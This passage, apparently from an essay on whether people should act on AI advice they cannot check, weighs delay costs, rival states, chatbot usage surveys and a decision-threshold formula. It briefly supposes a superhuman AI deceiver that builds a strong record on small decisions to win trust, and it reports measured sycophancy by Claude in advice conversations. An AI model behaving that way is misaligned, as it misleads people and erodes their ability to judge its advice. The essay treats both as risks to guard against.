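The rule would only delay some of the value. Mathematicians needed only weeks to explain the Jacobian counterexample for themselves. An AI's suggestion for a new drug can become a tested medicine after several years of trials, although that doesn't help patients who die in the meantime. But advice about a crisis loses its value before people can check it. By the time they know whether closing the schools in March was right, it is too late to act on the advice.

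Moorhouse and MacAskill give a reason why some moral questions may need answers soon, even though people can go on arguing about subjects like population ethics for centuries. If AI makes industry grow explosively, people could begin to settle other star systems within years or decades. The first settlers would claim essentially all the resources that humanity will ever reach, and they might keep them. Dividing those resources equally among everyone then alive could also be a lasting mistake.

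The rule would therefore give up much less value if people also put off choices they couldn't reverse. They could treat the rule as temporary and relax it once they had good ways to tell whether an AI was honest. Bentham's Bulldog expects that in 500 years people will either be dead or know whether they have solved that problem. But he thinks rapid technological change will force people to make many hard decisions quickly, perhaps faster than any human can.

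### Rivals who don't keep the rule

A country may wait while its rivals go ahead. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that companies will find it profitable to use AI they can't verify, because they keep the gains while the rest of society shares the risk. It recommends making companies liable for the damage, which a government can enforce. No court could reliably enforce the same liability against governments.

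A treaty to keep the rule would also be hard to enforce, because inspectors can count missiles but have no similar way to detect a president privately asking an AI a question. Bentham's Bulldog thinks competition will eventually push people to hand important decisions to AIs, whether or not they planned to.

A country that keeps the rule might not fall behind, though. If its rival's adviser is dishonest, the rival may be the one that suffers. But a disaster that started with the rival, such as a war or an engineered disease, could spread to everyone.

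In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber hopes AI advisers could reduce this kind of rivalry. If governments all had AIs that reasoned reliably and could trust each other's reasoning, each government would know that the others were hearing similar advice. They might then agree to avoid a race that endangered them all. Goldhaber lists several reasons for doubt, including that people may not be able to confirm that the advice is wise. He also expects such advisers to suggest hardware for verifying agreements. The strict rule could still allow this hardware if each side could inspect and test it without trusting the AI that designed it.

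### What people ask chatbots

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 639,000 conversations from different users, drawn from a random sample of a million from March and April 2026. In roughly 6 percent, people asked what they should do in their own lives. About three-quarters of these conversations concerned health, careers, relationships or money.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified 49 percent of messages as asking, 40 percent as doing (getting ChatGPT to produce something) and 11 percent as expressing feelings or views. Only 1.9 percent were about relationships and personal reflection. Asking includes requests for plain facts as well as advice. It was still the largest category outside work in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

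Personal advice looks more common in a survey of people than in a count of messages. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45 percent of 121 participants said they asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions at least a few times a week, while 87 percent used one that often for any purpose. Someone who asks for personal advice three times a week and for help with code a hundred times counts toward the 45 percent but adds little to personal advice's share of messages.

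None of these figures measures the share of use that the rule would exclude. Some personal guidance is checkable, such as the dose of a medicine, which a person can look up. Anthropic's 6 percent also leaves out uncheckable advice that isn't about the user's personal life, such as whether a manager should enter a new market.

Share of use is also a poor guide to share of value. Suppose a chatbot saves someone five minutes on each of 99 emails, and the same person once asks it whether to have a risky operation. The question about the operation is 1 percent of the use, but a bad answer could kill the person, and a good one could be worth far more than the eight hours saved on emails.

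People may also like advice that does them no good. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic (too ready to agree and praise) in 9 percent of the guidance conversations and 25 percent of those about relationships. Anthropic points out that the transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that people preferred the AI's advice, but that neither AI nor human advice changed what they did when their choices had real consequences.

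Asking people what they would pay for uncheckable advice wouldn't reliably measure its value, because they could easily misjudge it. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate that generative AI gave Americans at least $97 billion of value in 2024 beyond what it cost them, based on experiments in which people revealed how much they would pay for it. Researchers could run a similar experiment on advice alone, but it would measure only how much people thought the advice was worth.

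### When to accept unchecked advice

People who are willing to accept some unchecked advice need a way to decide when to accept it. Doctors face a similar problem when they must choose whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's method for finding the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good.

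For advice, let p be the probability that it is sound. Let G be the gain from following sound advice and L the loss from following bad advice, both compared with what people would have done without it. On average, following the advice gains pG and loses (1 − p)L. It is worth following if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

p > L / (G + L)

If the possible loss equals the possible gain, the threshold is 1/2, so people should follow advice that is more likely sound than not. The threshold rises to 9/10 if the loss is nine times the gain, and falls to 1/10 if the gain is nine times the loss. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the threshold as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), which is the same formula with the top and bottom divided by L.

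*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of low and high thresholds for treatment. Malaria can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when they think the patient probably has something else. Chemotherapy is so toxic that doctors want to be almost certain the patient has cancer before starting it.

Irreversible choices raise the threshold because people can't limit the loss by changing their minds. Suppose a sound policy would gain a country $10 billion a year for 50 years, and a bad one would lose it $10 billion a year. If people would notice and repeal a bad policy after five years, G is $500 billion and L is $50 billion, so the threshold is 50/550, or about 0.09. If nobody could repeal the bad policy, L would be $500 billion and the threshold would be 0.5.

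The option to wait can raise the threshold much further. Suppose the government could find out whether the permanent policy was sound by studying it for another year. If it was sound, waiting would cost only one year's gain, $10 billion. Acting now is better only if p × 10 is greater than (1 − p) × 500, so p has to be above 500/510, or about 0.98. If the study would reveal nothing, as may be true of a moral question, the threshold stays at 0.5 because waiting only delays the choice.

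If a rival follows the same advice, a government may lose more by refusing it, which lowers the threshold. If L is 90 and the rival's progress raises G from 10 to 20, the threshold falls from 0.9 to about 0.82. But the rival's decision doesn't make the advice more likely to be sound, so a government shouldn't raise its estimate of p just because it fears falling behind.

The strict rule amounts to setting the threshold at 1 for everything people can't check. That looks far too cautious for ordinary decisions, but it has one advantage: nobody has to estimate p. A superhuman deceiver would try hard to make people overestimate p, for instance by building up an excellent record on small decisions.

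But people may not need an exact estimate. Suppose a government can say only that p is between 0.3 and 0.95. It can follow the advice when the threshold is below 0.3, as it might be for a small trial of a new bus route. It should refuse when the threshold is above 0.95, as it could be for a constitution that nobody can amend. If the threshold falls within the range, the government can use partial checks to narrow the range, or look for a smaller, reversible version of the plan.
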